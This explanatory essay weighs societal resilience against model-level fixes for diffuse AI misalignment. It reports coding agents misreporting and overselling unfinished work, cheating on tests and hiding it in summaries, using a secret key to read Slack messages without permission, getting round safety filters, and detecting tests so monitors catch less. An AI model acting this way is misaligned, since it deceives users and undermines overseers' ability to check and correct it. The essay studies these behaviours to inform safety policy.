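# Does diffuse AI misalignment make societal resilience a higher priority than fixing the models?

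## What is diffuse misalignment, and what are the two ways to respond to it?

Diffuse misalignment is unwanted AI behaviour that appears in small amounts across many tasks and systems and serves no single hidden goal. Many of the documented examples come from coding agents, AI systems that write and change software largely on their own. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, described a typical example in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had asked Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can work on one task while another waits. The new version also had to let users interrupt it at several points.

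The agent wrote a sensible plan. It then added asynchronous copies of most of the functions, but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruptions and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because the code they covered had not changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said no.

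Reports like this are common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

### Misalignment, mistakes and scheming

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. By this definition, poor work is a sign of misalignment rather than incompetence only if the system could have done better, or could at least have admitted that it had not. The agent in Greenblatt's story gave the right answer as soon as someone asked, so it could have put that answer in its report.

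Other cases look more like ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that had to repair a database with missing tables. It added a setup routine and said the tables would now exist, but the user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent looked again only after the user complained, and found that its routine discarded every command because each block of commands began with a comment. It may not have noticed this earlier. The user was misled either way, but the model's developer needs to know whether the cause was a lack of skill, which a more capable model would fix, or poor incentives, which would have to be improved. Greenblatt admits that the distinction is unclear in many of the examples.

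One way to avoid this difficulty is to ignore intent. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) counts an agent as overclaiming when its final response reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened.

In scheming, by contrast, an AI deliberately deceives its developers to pursue a goal of its own that outlasts the task. A scheming system therefore has reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test, and to keep lying under questioning if the truth would get it retrained. Diffuse misalignment mostly lacks this guardedness. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents on 37 coding tasks about the state of their work, and the agents answered 93.6% of the questions. Readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%. The agents therefore disclosed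 much of the missing information when asked. This is only weak evidence against scheming, since a careful schemer could also be candid about small matters.

The opposite error is to treat any bad behaviour as evidence of scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language, in which researchers relied on their impressions and never stated what more mundane explanation might fit. A chimpanzee called Nim produced a famous 16-sign "sentence" that consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

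### How rules of thumb can mislead without a plan

For AI systems, a more mundane explanation starts with how neural networks work. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) examined language models that do sums and found what its subtitle calls a bag of heuristics. Individual neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result within a certain range, and their combined effects produce an answer without a general procedure for addition. A model's conduct at work could also come from many separate heuristics.

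*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, describes how training might produce this. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to high scores. For example, a coding agent's score might be the number of tests it passes plus a grade from a second model that judges its work. One pattern might lead the agent to pass tests, including faulty ones. Another might lead it to write whatever the grader scores highly. If the agent skips a difficult step, writes a confident summary and gets a good grade, training strengthens both the skipping and the confident summary, and neither has to involve anything beyond the current task.

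Mallen and Shlegeris call such a collection a kludge, and contrast it with two more unified kinds of motivation. A fitness-seeker pursues reward or something close to it. A schemer has a longer-term goal, and cooperates in training to stay in a position to achieve it. All three can score equally well, so a developer cannot tell from good scores alone which one it has built.

Greenblatt thinks current AI systems are mostly kludges that tend overall to make their work look successful, even when that makes it less successful. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking and thinks its main cause is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check.

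The kludge may not be stable, because a rule of thumb fits only the situations that produced it. If a model has no habit for an unfamiliar training task but can work out what would score well, training will favour a more general motive, which could be fitness-seeking or scheming. But Mallen and Shlegeris note that developers may use only a few kinds of scoring, in which case a few narrow motives would be enough, and that quick habits take less computation than reasoning about distant goals. Whether the kludge is stable is an open question, and the case for treating diffuse misalignment as its own problem partly depends on the answer.

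Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach the same contrast through statistics. They ask how much of a model's error changes when it attempts the same task again. For squared error, the share is

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

If the right answer is 10 and a model gives 8 every time, the error is all bias and the incoherence is 0. If it alternates between 8 and 12, the average squared error is the same, but the incoherence is 1. Hägele and colleagues found that the effect of model size on incoherence varied across experiments, and concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to remove it. They expect AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

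However, incoherence is not a test for scheming. An agent that skips the awkward step on every run has an incoherence near 0, but it may do so out of bad habit rather than in pursuit of a goal. Errors from apparent-success-seeking consistently make work look finished. So diffuse misalignment can be quite regular, and its errors may not cancel out.

### Where the two responses act

A model-level fix is a change the developer makes to a model, its training or how it is served so that the model misbehaves less. Examples are better grading of hard tasks and a filter on the model's outputs.

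Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience as a society's ability to resist harm from AI, absorb what it cannot prevent, recover afterwards, and adapt so that the next shock does less damage. An outside audit before a system goes into use helps society resist harm. Keeping a person in the loop helps it absorb a failure, because the work can continue when the AI breaks down. Incident response plans help it recover, and new standards or insurance rules help it adapt. Many of these measures are downstream checks, meaning anything outside the model that catches, limits or repairs its errors after it has acted.

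*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) places both responses on one causal chain with five stages. Its running example is a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to write phishing emails tailored to trick a company's staff into giving up access.

| Stage | In the phishing example | What can act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write convincing messages | Training the model to refuse such requests |
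| Diffusion | The model becomes available to users | Releasing it in stages, or only through the company's own servers |
| Use | The criminal generates the emails | Avoidance: making staff contact details harder to find |
| Initial harm | An email works and the criminal gets into the system | Defence: staff training, warnings on suspect mail, tight limits on access |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms maker's secrets to a foreign state | Remedy: planting false documents among the real ones |

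Model-level fixes belong to the first two rows. The other three rows cover what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. They use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep adapting by spotting risks, choosing and implementing responses, and measuring the results.

Bernardi and colleagues compare the two responses to mitigation and adaptation in climate policy. Mitigation cuts emissions at the source, while adaptation, such as building flood defences, reduces the damage from the warming that still happens. Flood defences do not remove the need to cut emissions. The comparison has limits, as Bernardi and colleagues partly concede. The route from an AI system to a harm is often far more indirect and unpredictable than the route from carbon dioxide to a flood, so it is harder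 to know which defences to build.

Bernardi's essay *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* also draws a comparison with road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. Speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving fit the argument for resilience well, but the essay also credits crumple zones and airbags, which are changes to the car. The history of road safety therefore supports both making society more resilient and fixing the models.

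### The chain applied to two cases

Unlike phishing, diffuse misalignment has no attacker, so a better test of the framework is another example from Bernardi and colleagues, the gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers. At the use stage, nobody intends harm. Institutions hand decisions to AI because it looks cheaper or better, and they add AI auditors as the output becomes harder for people to follow. The initial harm occurs when AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them. The impact ranges from bad individual decisions, through people losing the ability to decide for themselves, to a permanent loss of control.

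Avoidance in this case could mean not automating certain roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as regulators require trials of new drugs. For defence, Bernardi and colleagues suggest compulsory human oversight, audits of provisional decisions and protection for whistleblowers. As remedies, they propose shared incident reports to help institutions connect scattered failures, and agencies with the power to remove a harmful AI decision-maker. They offer all of these as illustrations, without vouching for any.

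Oddly, their list of defences includes investing in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. The framework therefore relies on a model-level fix where oversight fails.

Greenblatt's unfinished conversion also fits, though fitting it requires some choices. Training that rewards reports for looking complete is part of development, and selling the agent as a coding tool is part of diffusion. The use is an ordinary request. Bernardi and colleagues say the analyst has some freedom in deciding what counts as the initial harm in an accident. The natural candidate here is the moment a developer accepts the work as done. The impact follows when other work builds on the unfinished conversion, or when someone tries to interrupt the program and can't.

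Avoidance would mean giving agents only tasks that come with a check agreed in advance. The obvious defence is a test that starts the program and interrupts it, and the remedy is to go back to the old functions, which the agent had left in place. A similar defence worked when a quick spot-check by Greenblatt showed that the program was broken. The work then took several more rounds of prompting. When explicitly told to remove the old versions, the agent again did only part of the job and again failed to mention it.

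That case was easy because the program visibly failed. The failure is harder to notice in one of the test scenarios built by Smyth and colleagues, where an agent must decide whether to release a payments service with 221 files. One of the planted defects is a function that handles a batch of accounts but checks permission only for the first. If an agent never opens the relevant file but reports a full review, nothing crashes. In a real company, customers might be the first to notice, and the company would then have to refund them.

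### Two views, three questions

The case for putting resilience first has three main parts. First, nobody can fix every model, because there are many developers, some release models without safeguards, and anyone can alter an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer has published. Second, checking an AI's work where it takes effect catches bad results regardless of who built the model or what went wrong inside it. Third, if no hidden intelligence is steering the failures, they resemble the errors that auditors, inspectors and insurers have always dealt with.

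The opposing view is that a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy, so society has to repeat the check on every task. Worse, training a model to look successful also trains it to get past whoever checks its work. Greenblatt saw write-ups mislead AI reviewers, occasionally even when the reviewers' instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Even a check that works only identifies bad work, and someone still has to produce good work. On problems where experts disagree, there may be no dependable check.

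People who argue about this often conflate three questions. A hypothetical example helps separate them. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and misreport 10% of them, and outside checks catch 90% of the bad reports. Then 10,000 bad reports go undetected.

Resilience is plainly useful in this example, since the figure would be 100,000 without the checks. But usefulness is a low standard, and hardly anyone in the debate denies that some checks meet it.

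Whether resilience deserves more at the margin depends on what the next unit of money or effort would achieve. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 95% leaves 5,000 bad reports, and so does cutting the misreporting rate from 10% to 5%. The better choice is whichever improvement takes less money or effort, after allowing for what would happen anyway. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix the more noticeable faults fairly quickly, while Bengio and colleagues observe that individual parties tend to underinvest in resilience because its benefits are so widely shared. Both points favour resilience somewhat. Total spending is a poorer guide. Bengio and colleagues call known resilience funding small compared with overall investment in AI, but the relevant comparison is with spending on fixing AI, not on building it.

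The strongest claim for resilience is that it can replace model-level fixes. If agents take on ten times as many tasks and misreport at the same rate, checks must catch 99% of the bad reports to hold the number that get through at 10,000, even as the models get better at making bad reports look right. Neither Bernardi and colleagues nor Bengio and colleagues make this claim; both describe resilience as a complement to work on the models.

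## How often do deployed AI systems misbehave in small ways, and is there a pattern?

The 10% misreporting rate in the example above was hypothetical, and no single real figure could replace it. Published rates of everyday misbehaviour range from below 0.01% to above 50%, mostly because researchers measure different behaviours on different tasks. Agents that misreport their work tend to make it look better than it is, and this pattern is clearer than how often the failures occur.

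### What one heavy user saw

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research draws mainly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The unfinished conversion to asynchronous code was one of many incidents. In another, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", a language model's failure to infer "B is A" after learning "A is B". He told it to work on its own and be thorough. It often skipped substantial parts of the project and didn't mention this in its report.

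Sometimes the agent clearly had the missing information. One agent ran a script to set up new computers, which printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines, and when he asked, the agent knew about the failure. Another agent wrote questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but it included the answer to an intermediate step in the question text. It displayed a neat sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but named the flaw at once when asked whether it noticed any issues.

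Greenblatt saw more outright cheating with Opus 4.6. He once had several agents try different ways to raise a score, then had another agent merge their approaches. One approach got its high score by blatantly cheating. The merging agent didn't clearly point this out, and Greenblatt wasted time tuning the combination. When he asked, the agent immediately confirmed the cheating.

Cheating was most common on very hard tasks where a forbidden shortcut resembled the proper method. For example, someone building a software attack might reasonably simulate one stage while working on the next, but agents sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes. On some groups of tasks like this, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

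These failures follow a pattern. The parts that agents skipped were usually the harder ones, where a gap would not show immediately. Greenblatt almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a poor job, and agents that did admit failure tended to blame something outside their control. If agents were just careless, they would also skip easy parts and sometimes undersell good work.

Greenblatt says he has not seen Anthropic's models tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. That is slightly generous, because he also describes agents typing a required statement that they had completed a checklist when they had not. Still, the agents usually answered direct questions honestly, which makes the problem easier to uncover by asking.

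### Why the failures might lean this way

Greenblatt's main explanation is poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. If graders penalise visible failures but miss omissions, leaving out the hardest part of a task is safer than attempting it.

Greenblatt suspects that something similar happened in the asynchronous conversion. The existing tests used the old functions. Training may have penalized agents both for changing tests, a common way to cheat, and for making tests fail. Leaving the old code in place avoided both penalties but left the new code untested. This is a guess, because he could not inspect the training process.

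The timing of early stopping offers some support. A model can work with only a limited amount of text, and Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before reaching that limit. In training, exceeding the limit may have meant failing the task. Opus 4.6 has room for five times as much text and left far fewer tasks badly incomplete. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the extra room and a moderate part to a change in the underlying tendency to stop early.

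OpenAI explains its own models' misbehaviour differently. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes the company as blaming "overeagerness to complete the task" and a habit of reading instructions too permissively. That explanation more obviously fits an agent that does too much, such as using a password nobody offered it, than one that quietly does too little. Greenblatt has seen some overeager behaviour as well, and thinks it may have a similar cause.

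All of this comes from one researcher, Greenblatt, who uses agents in an unusual way. He often gives them very large, difficult tasks that are not standard software work, and leaves them to run unattended for long periods. He expects people who work closely with an agent on typical programming tasks to see fewer problems. Apart from the figure for cheating, he reports impressions rather than counts.

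In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that within a year this behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts concern tasks that are as hard for the models of 2027 as his tasks were for Opus, so a future model that handles today's tasks honestly but oversells its work on harder ones would count against him. He was more confident about a fix for early stopping than for overselling, and he thought similar misbehaviour would very likely persist on work where human experts often disagree about quality.

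### Are the errors consistent or random?

Hägele and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since they expect capable models to fail mostly in unpredictable ways. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions in graduate-level science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), real software problems with automatic tests (SWE-bench), and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals.

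To separate consistent errors from random ones, they generally collected at least 30 attempts at each question. For the software problems, they recorded which tests the model's code passed on each attempt. For example, an attempt at a problem with four tests would get four scores, with 1 for each pass and 0 for each failure.

- Agent A passes the first three tests and fails the fourth on every attempt. Its average squared error is 1/4. All of that is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0.
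- Agent B also passes three tests on every attempt, but the one it fails is random. Its average squared error is also 1/4. It passes each test three-quarters of the time, so its squared bias is (1/4)² = 1/16. The remaining 3/16 is variance, and its error-incoherence is (3/16) / (1/4) = 0.75.

The two agents would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but A's work is much easier to check because the checker soon learns to look at the fourth test.

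The clearest finding is that, in every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. These questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split attempts at the same question into a shorter half and a longer half. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half, although both halves were about equally accurate. This still doesn't establish the cause. Some questions may have several wrong answers that only a long argument can make plausible, in which case the inconsistency comes partly from the question.

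The results for model size are weaker. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, larger models were as incoherent as smaller ones or more so, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that greater size helped the models learn the goal more than it helped them reach it reliably.

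Repetition reduces random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Combining several attempts could therefore improve agent B's results, but agent A would still fail the fourth test on every one of a hundred attempts. They point out that combining attempts is often impractical for agents that act in the world, since these agents usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

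### Does a wrong answer on a benchmark count as misalignment?

*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026), published soon after the paper appeared, first objects that the incoherence ratio ignores the size of the error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost perfectly "incoherent", yet it would hardly ever be wrong and could pursue a goal very effectively. A rock would be perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time.

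His second objection is that a consistent error may come from a lack of ability. The small models in the step-by-step experiment missed the lowest point because they couldn't follow the procedure, so their failure isn't evidence of what a capable model would aim for. He also found the evidence on model size mixed at best. In Gemma 3, another model family, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest group.

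A reply from the paper's team accepted part of this criticism. It agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment and that the word "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", though its abstract keeps the prediction about industrial accidents. Another response, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

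The critics are right that most of these errors are not misalignment in the sense used here. A model that answers a chemistry question as well as it can and gets it wrong has not acted against anyone's intentions. Of the main tasks, only the questions about a model's own attitudes come close to measuring misalignment, and they test its self-descriptions rather than its behavior.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a limitation that better explains their disagreement with Greenblatt. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developer wanted. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tasks, where an answer key or software tests define success. Greenblatt thinks the second gap is the main source of the problem, and he sees overselling mostly on work that has no answer key.

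So the two accounts mostly describe different kinds of task. Hägele and colleagues even expect the second gap to dominate where developers specify goals badly, because the other sources of error should shrink as models improve. If they are right, better models could have fewer random failures, and a larger share of their failures could be the kind Greenblatt describes.

Both patterns can also appear in the same piece of work. Suppose agent B, which fails a random test each time, always reports that all four tests passed. The error in its code has an incoherence of 0.75, while the error in its report has an incoherence of 0, since it overstates the number of passes by one every time. Its user can predict that the report will omit a failure, but not which one. Researchers could measure how common this combination is by having agents repeat hard-to-check tasks many times and scoring the work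 and the report separately.

### Measured rates in 2026

Standard safety tests are a poor measure of how often models misbehave in normal use, because developers fill them with prompts likely to cause trouble and models often detect that they are being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe an alternative they developed at OpenAI. They take real conversations with an existing model, delete its last reply, and have a new model write a new one. An AI grader then checks these replies for misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they apply the same grader to its real conversations and compare the results.

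They did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking that had appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the company's safety tests before the model's release in September, applies the method to coding agents. OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks from its own staff, and a monitor rated any misbehaviour from 1 to 4. The lower levels include overstated confidence and false claims of success. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret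 key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also from September, counts cases where the model worked around safety filters or permission checks, based on monitoring of the company's own use. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post that cites Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, gives a figure for overselling, the share of dishonest summaries in a test of how models describe their coding work.

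| Behaviour | Model and setting | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | GPT-5.4, real ChatGPT conversations | 0.035% of replies | Williams and colleagues |
| Misbehaviour at level 1 or 2 | GPT-6 Astra, replayed staff coding tasks | 13.62% of tasks | OpenAI |
| Misbehaviour at level 3 or above | GPT-6 Astra, the same tasks | 0.063% of tasks | OpenAI |
| Working around safeguards | Claude Mythos 5.1, use inside Anthropic | Below 0.01% of completions | Anthropic |
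| Dishonest summaries of code | Claude Fable 5, a test | 4.6% | Digital Applied |

The gap between the lowest and highest rates in the table is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's figure excludes ordinary overselling. It is also a share of completions (single stretches of model output), and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one task. If a task took 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% would mean that up to 2% of tasks contained an incident.

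OpenAI's figures are the most useful for judging diffuse misalignment, because they cover minor and serious misbehaviour on the same tasks. The monitor flagged minor misbehaviour in about 7,400 tasks and serious misbehaviour in 34, a ratio of more than 200 to 1. Serious flags fell by 53% from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, while minor flags fell by only 30%.

These figures call for caution, partly because Astra wrote only the last turn of each task and another AI model simulated the responses of most of the tools it used. The monitor judged misbehaviour by reading Astra's private reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information there. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor detected less of the misbehaviour. Astra's reasoning also mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for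 Sol. Serious flags still fell by about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model mentioned this possibility, but that is reassuring only if Astra tends to mention its suspicions.

### Is it getting better?

Measured rates of misbehaviour depend heavily on the test. When OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some extremely hard hacking problems, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit it 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. In simulated office work with the standard instructions about when to ask for approval, the share of tasks with a bad outcome fell from 8.0% to 3.0%. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that the biggest improvements came in areas related to a recent security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that improvements were much smaller in more realistic settings. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of the planted-shortcut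 test, but it did penalise cheating elsewhere in training.

Sol is evidence that progress is uneven. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the independent evaluation group METR found that Sol cheated more than any other publicly tested model. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to hide what it had done. METR also estimated the length of the tasks Sol can complete, measured by how long they would take a human. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

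Sol's behaviour is also hard to explain as an unthinking habit. The news site Forkast reports that the model often described a strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played it down or left it out of its summary for the user. Greenblatt suspected that "subconscious" drives caused most of the misbehaviour he saw in Anthropic's models. He may be right about those models, but at least one widely used system appears to have recognised that it was cheating and withheld this from users.

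Anthropic's results are mixed too. Digital Applied reports a dishonest-summary rate of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with the 4.6% for Fable 5. One would expect a fall of that size from Greenblatt's 70% forecast. According to Anthropic, the later Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it was more willing than other recent Claude models to say something it knew was false when it was instructed to and the harm seemed low.

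Greenblatt would probably not accept a good system card as proof that his forecast had come true. He found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much worse in use than Anthropic's descriptions led him to expect. He attributes this partly to his unusual tasks and partly to Anthropic relying too much on its own measures and staff's experience. These reasons don't explain the whole gap, and he thinks commercial incentives may have played a role.

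The available rates can't settle the matter, because none of them covers the work where he saw the most trouble. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. OpenAI's replayed tasks came from its own employees, who are better placed than most customers to notice a bad result. With Astra, OpenAI began to monitor all customer use that involves tools, so it may soon be able to publish a rate for paying users. But a monitor that flags an overstated report does not record whether the user believed it or, if they did, how it affected them.

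## Why might resilience deserve priority over fixing models?

An overstated report does harm only if someone relies on it. A user who tests the work first loses a little time, while a user who builds on it may lose much more. The case for putting resilience first starts from this difference, and it has five premises:

1. No developer can remove all misbehaviour from a model.
2. Many developers make models, and some publish them for anyone to alter, so no single fix reaches them all.
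3. Some harm arises between systems and institutions, even when no single model is at fault.
4. Defences outside the model work whatever the cause of the problem.
5. Developers already have commercial reasons to fix their models, while resilience is a public good that nobody has enough reason to fund.

These premises come from several writers, most of whom were discussing other problems. The first four support having some defences outside the model. Only the claim about funding bears directly on how to spend additional money.

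### No developer can remove all misbehaviour

The AI researcher Pedro Ortega makes a broad version of this claim in *Beyond Alignment*. He calls AI "pluripotent", a term for stem cells that can turn into almost any kind of cell. The maker of a spam filter can foresee most of the ways it might fail because it does only one job, but a general model does so many that nobody can list in advance everything it should and shouldn't do. Developers therefore train it on simpler goals that leave something out, and the model may satisfy the wording of a goal but not its purpose.

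Societies have a similar difficulty with people. James Madison wrote in 1788, in defence of the proposed US Constitution, that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. Political thinkers of the time designed governments that did not depend on virtuous rulers. Competing interests would check one another, and courts and elections would correct mistakes. Ortega wants to treat AI the same way. People would monitor AI systems, hold someone responsible for any harm, and keep a means of shutting the systems down, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.

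The premise is almost certainly true. OpenAI's monitor still flagged minor misbehaviour in about one in seven of GPT-6 Astra's replayed tasks.

But the comparison with rulers supports resilience less than it seems to. A developer can retrain a model and release the new version to every customer, which Madison had no way to do with a ruler. Societies also work on people's character and skill directly. Doctors, for example, train for years before they treat patients alone, and malpractice courts add to that training rather than replace it. And dividing power works because rivals have different aims, which may not be true of two copies of the same model.

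Ortega mainly criticizes the hope of giving AI a complete and lasting set of human values. Getting a coding agent to admit that it skipped a step is a much smaller goal, and it is worth achieving even if other faults remain. Ortega's proposals include stress tests and more openness about how models work, and developers would have to do much of this work.

### One fix does not reach every model

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, proposed resilience as one of the main defences against AI risks in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They returned to the subject in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, responding to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson thinks AI is abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from selling models that are too dangerous.

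Kapoor and Narayanan reply that such restrictions delay dangerous capabilities only briefly. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If restrictions can delay a dangerous capability by only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for its arrival. Relying on restrictions alone is also risky, because one breakthrough that lowered the cost of training could make them ineffective and leave society unprepared.

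This argument is about misuse, meaning harm that people do with AI on purpose, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. Its second premise is considerably weaker when applied to models that mislead honest users. An attacker refused by one model can look for another, so a single unguarded model may be enough. An honest user has no reason to look for a model that oversells its work.

Suppose the developers of models that account for 80% of all use halve their models' misreporting rate, and other developers change nothing. If the rate was the same across all models, the number of misreports falls by 40%. If the same developers instead made their models refuse to help with cyberattacks, attackers could switch to other models, and the number of attacks might hardly fall.

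*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives an example of each kind. School students who use open-source AI to make humiliating fake images of girls are misusing it, and will avoid any model that refuses. An employer who uses a language model to screen job applications may amplify racial bias without meaning to. The developer could help every employer who uses the model this way by fixing it.

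Model fixes will still not reach some honest users. Some may run an open-weight model because it is cheap or keeps their data private, and its developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded. Others may not notice that their model oversells its work, and so keep using it. Outside checks are the main protection for both groups.

Two of Kapoor and Narayanan's other reasons for preferring resilience are also weaker when the user is honest. They object that restrictions burden AI companies for harm that an attacker is directly responsible for. But a company is much closer to being responsible if its own agent misreports its work to a paying customer. They also want a higher bar for measures that address anticipated harms rather than demonstrated ones. But it is already well documented that coding agents oversell their work, though not how much harm this does.

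They also compare resilience with a different alternative, restricting access to models rather than training them better. Someone could accept all their arguments against restrictions and still think the next dollar is best spent on better grading of hard tasks.

### Some harm arises between systems

Brian Jackson of RAND, an American research organisation, comes closer to the problem of diffuse misalignment in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026). Jackson expects trouble both from AI that misbehaves and from people who misuse it, ranging from minor mistakes to physical damage.

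The argument draws on Charles Perrow's claim in *Normal Accidents* that some accidents are inevitable in systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that failures in different parts can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that the parts have little spare time or capacity between them, so a fault spreads before anyone can understand it. Companies are now adding fast and unpredictable AI agents to systems that already have both features. Jackson therefore predicts "normal AI accidents" and concludes that a lasting strategy depends less on how developers build models than on how people deploy them.

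There is some evidence that companies are deploying agents before they are ready. Jackson cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI. Almost a quarter used agents at least moderately, but only one in five had a mature system for governing them. Jackson also lists incidents in which agents leaked sensitive information, wiped a company's code or hacked other agents in the same firm.

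Not all of these incidents support the premise, however. An agent that deletes code it should have kept has done something wrong by itself, and better training might have prevented it. A case in which every system works as intended would support the premise better. For example, a retailer's agent might cancel orders whenever deliveries look late, while its supplier's agent cuts production whenever customers cancel. Both follow reasonable instructions, but together they could turn a short delay into empty shelves. Keeping more stock or having a person confirm large cancellations would help, but making either model more honest would not.

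Better models can still prevent many accidents that involve several systems. Suppose an accident happens only when two agents fail on the same job, and each fails independently 1% of the time. On average, one job in every 10,000 will end in an accident. If developers halve both agents' failure rates, the accident rate falls by three-quarters, to one in every 40,000.

Perrow thought that some accidents would happen however effective the conventional safety devices were. If he was right, another layer of review may do less good than looser coupling, such as a delay before an agent's decision takes effect.

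### Outside defences work whatever the cause

Kapoor and Narayanan's best example comes from computer security. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to other software to find the ones that make it fail. For years, fuzzers and similar tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these tools, including attackers, but defenders could make better use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. This improved protection against attacks from any source. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the wider history was sometimes painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

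They make a similar argument about biological attacks. An attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and screening helps whether or not an AI advised the customer.

Safeguards that work regardless of cause also help when an honest user gets bad work. A simple test would have caught Greenblatt's unfinished conversion whether the agent was careless, incapable or dishonest, or if a human programmer had done the work. People can then fix a failure without first deciding whether it counts as misalignment, which is useful because the distinction is often unclear.

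Defending against biological attacks involves a bottleneck that diffuse misalignment lacks. An attacker needs physical supplies, and defenders can concentrate on the few places that sell them, whereas a bad report only has to reach a person who believes it. Society would need many different checks, because the right check for a payments service is useless for a legal brief. Each check works whatever the cause of the failure, but only on the kind of work it was built for, so one defence won't necessarily cover most of the problem.

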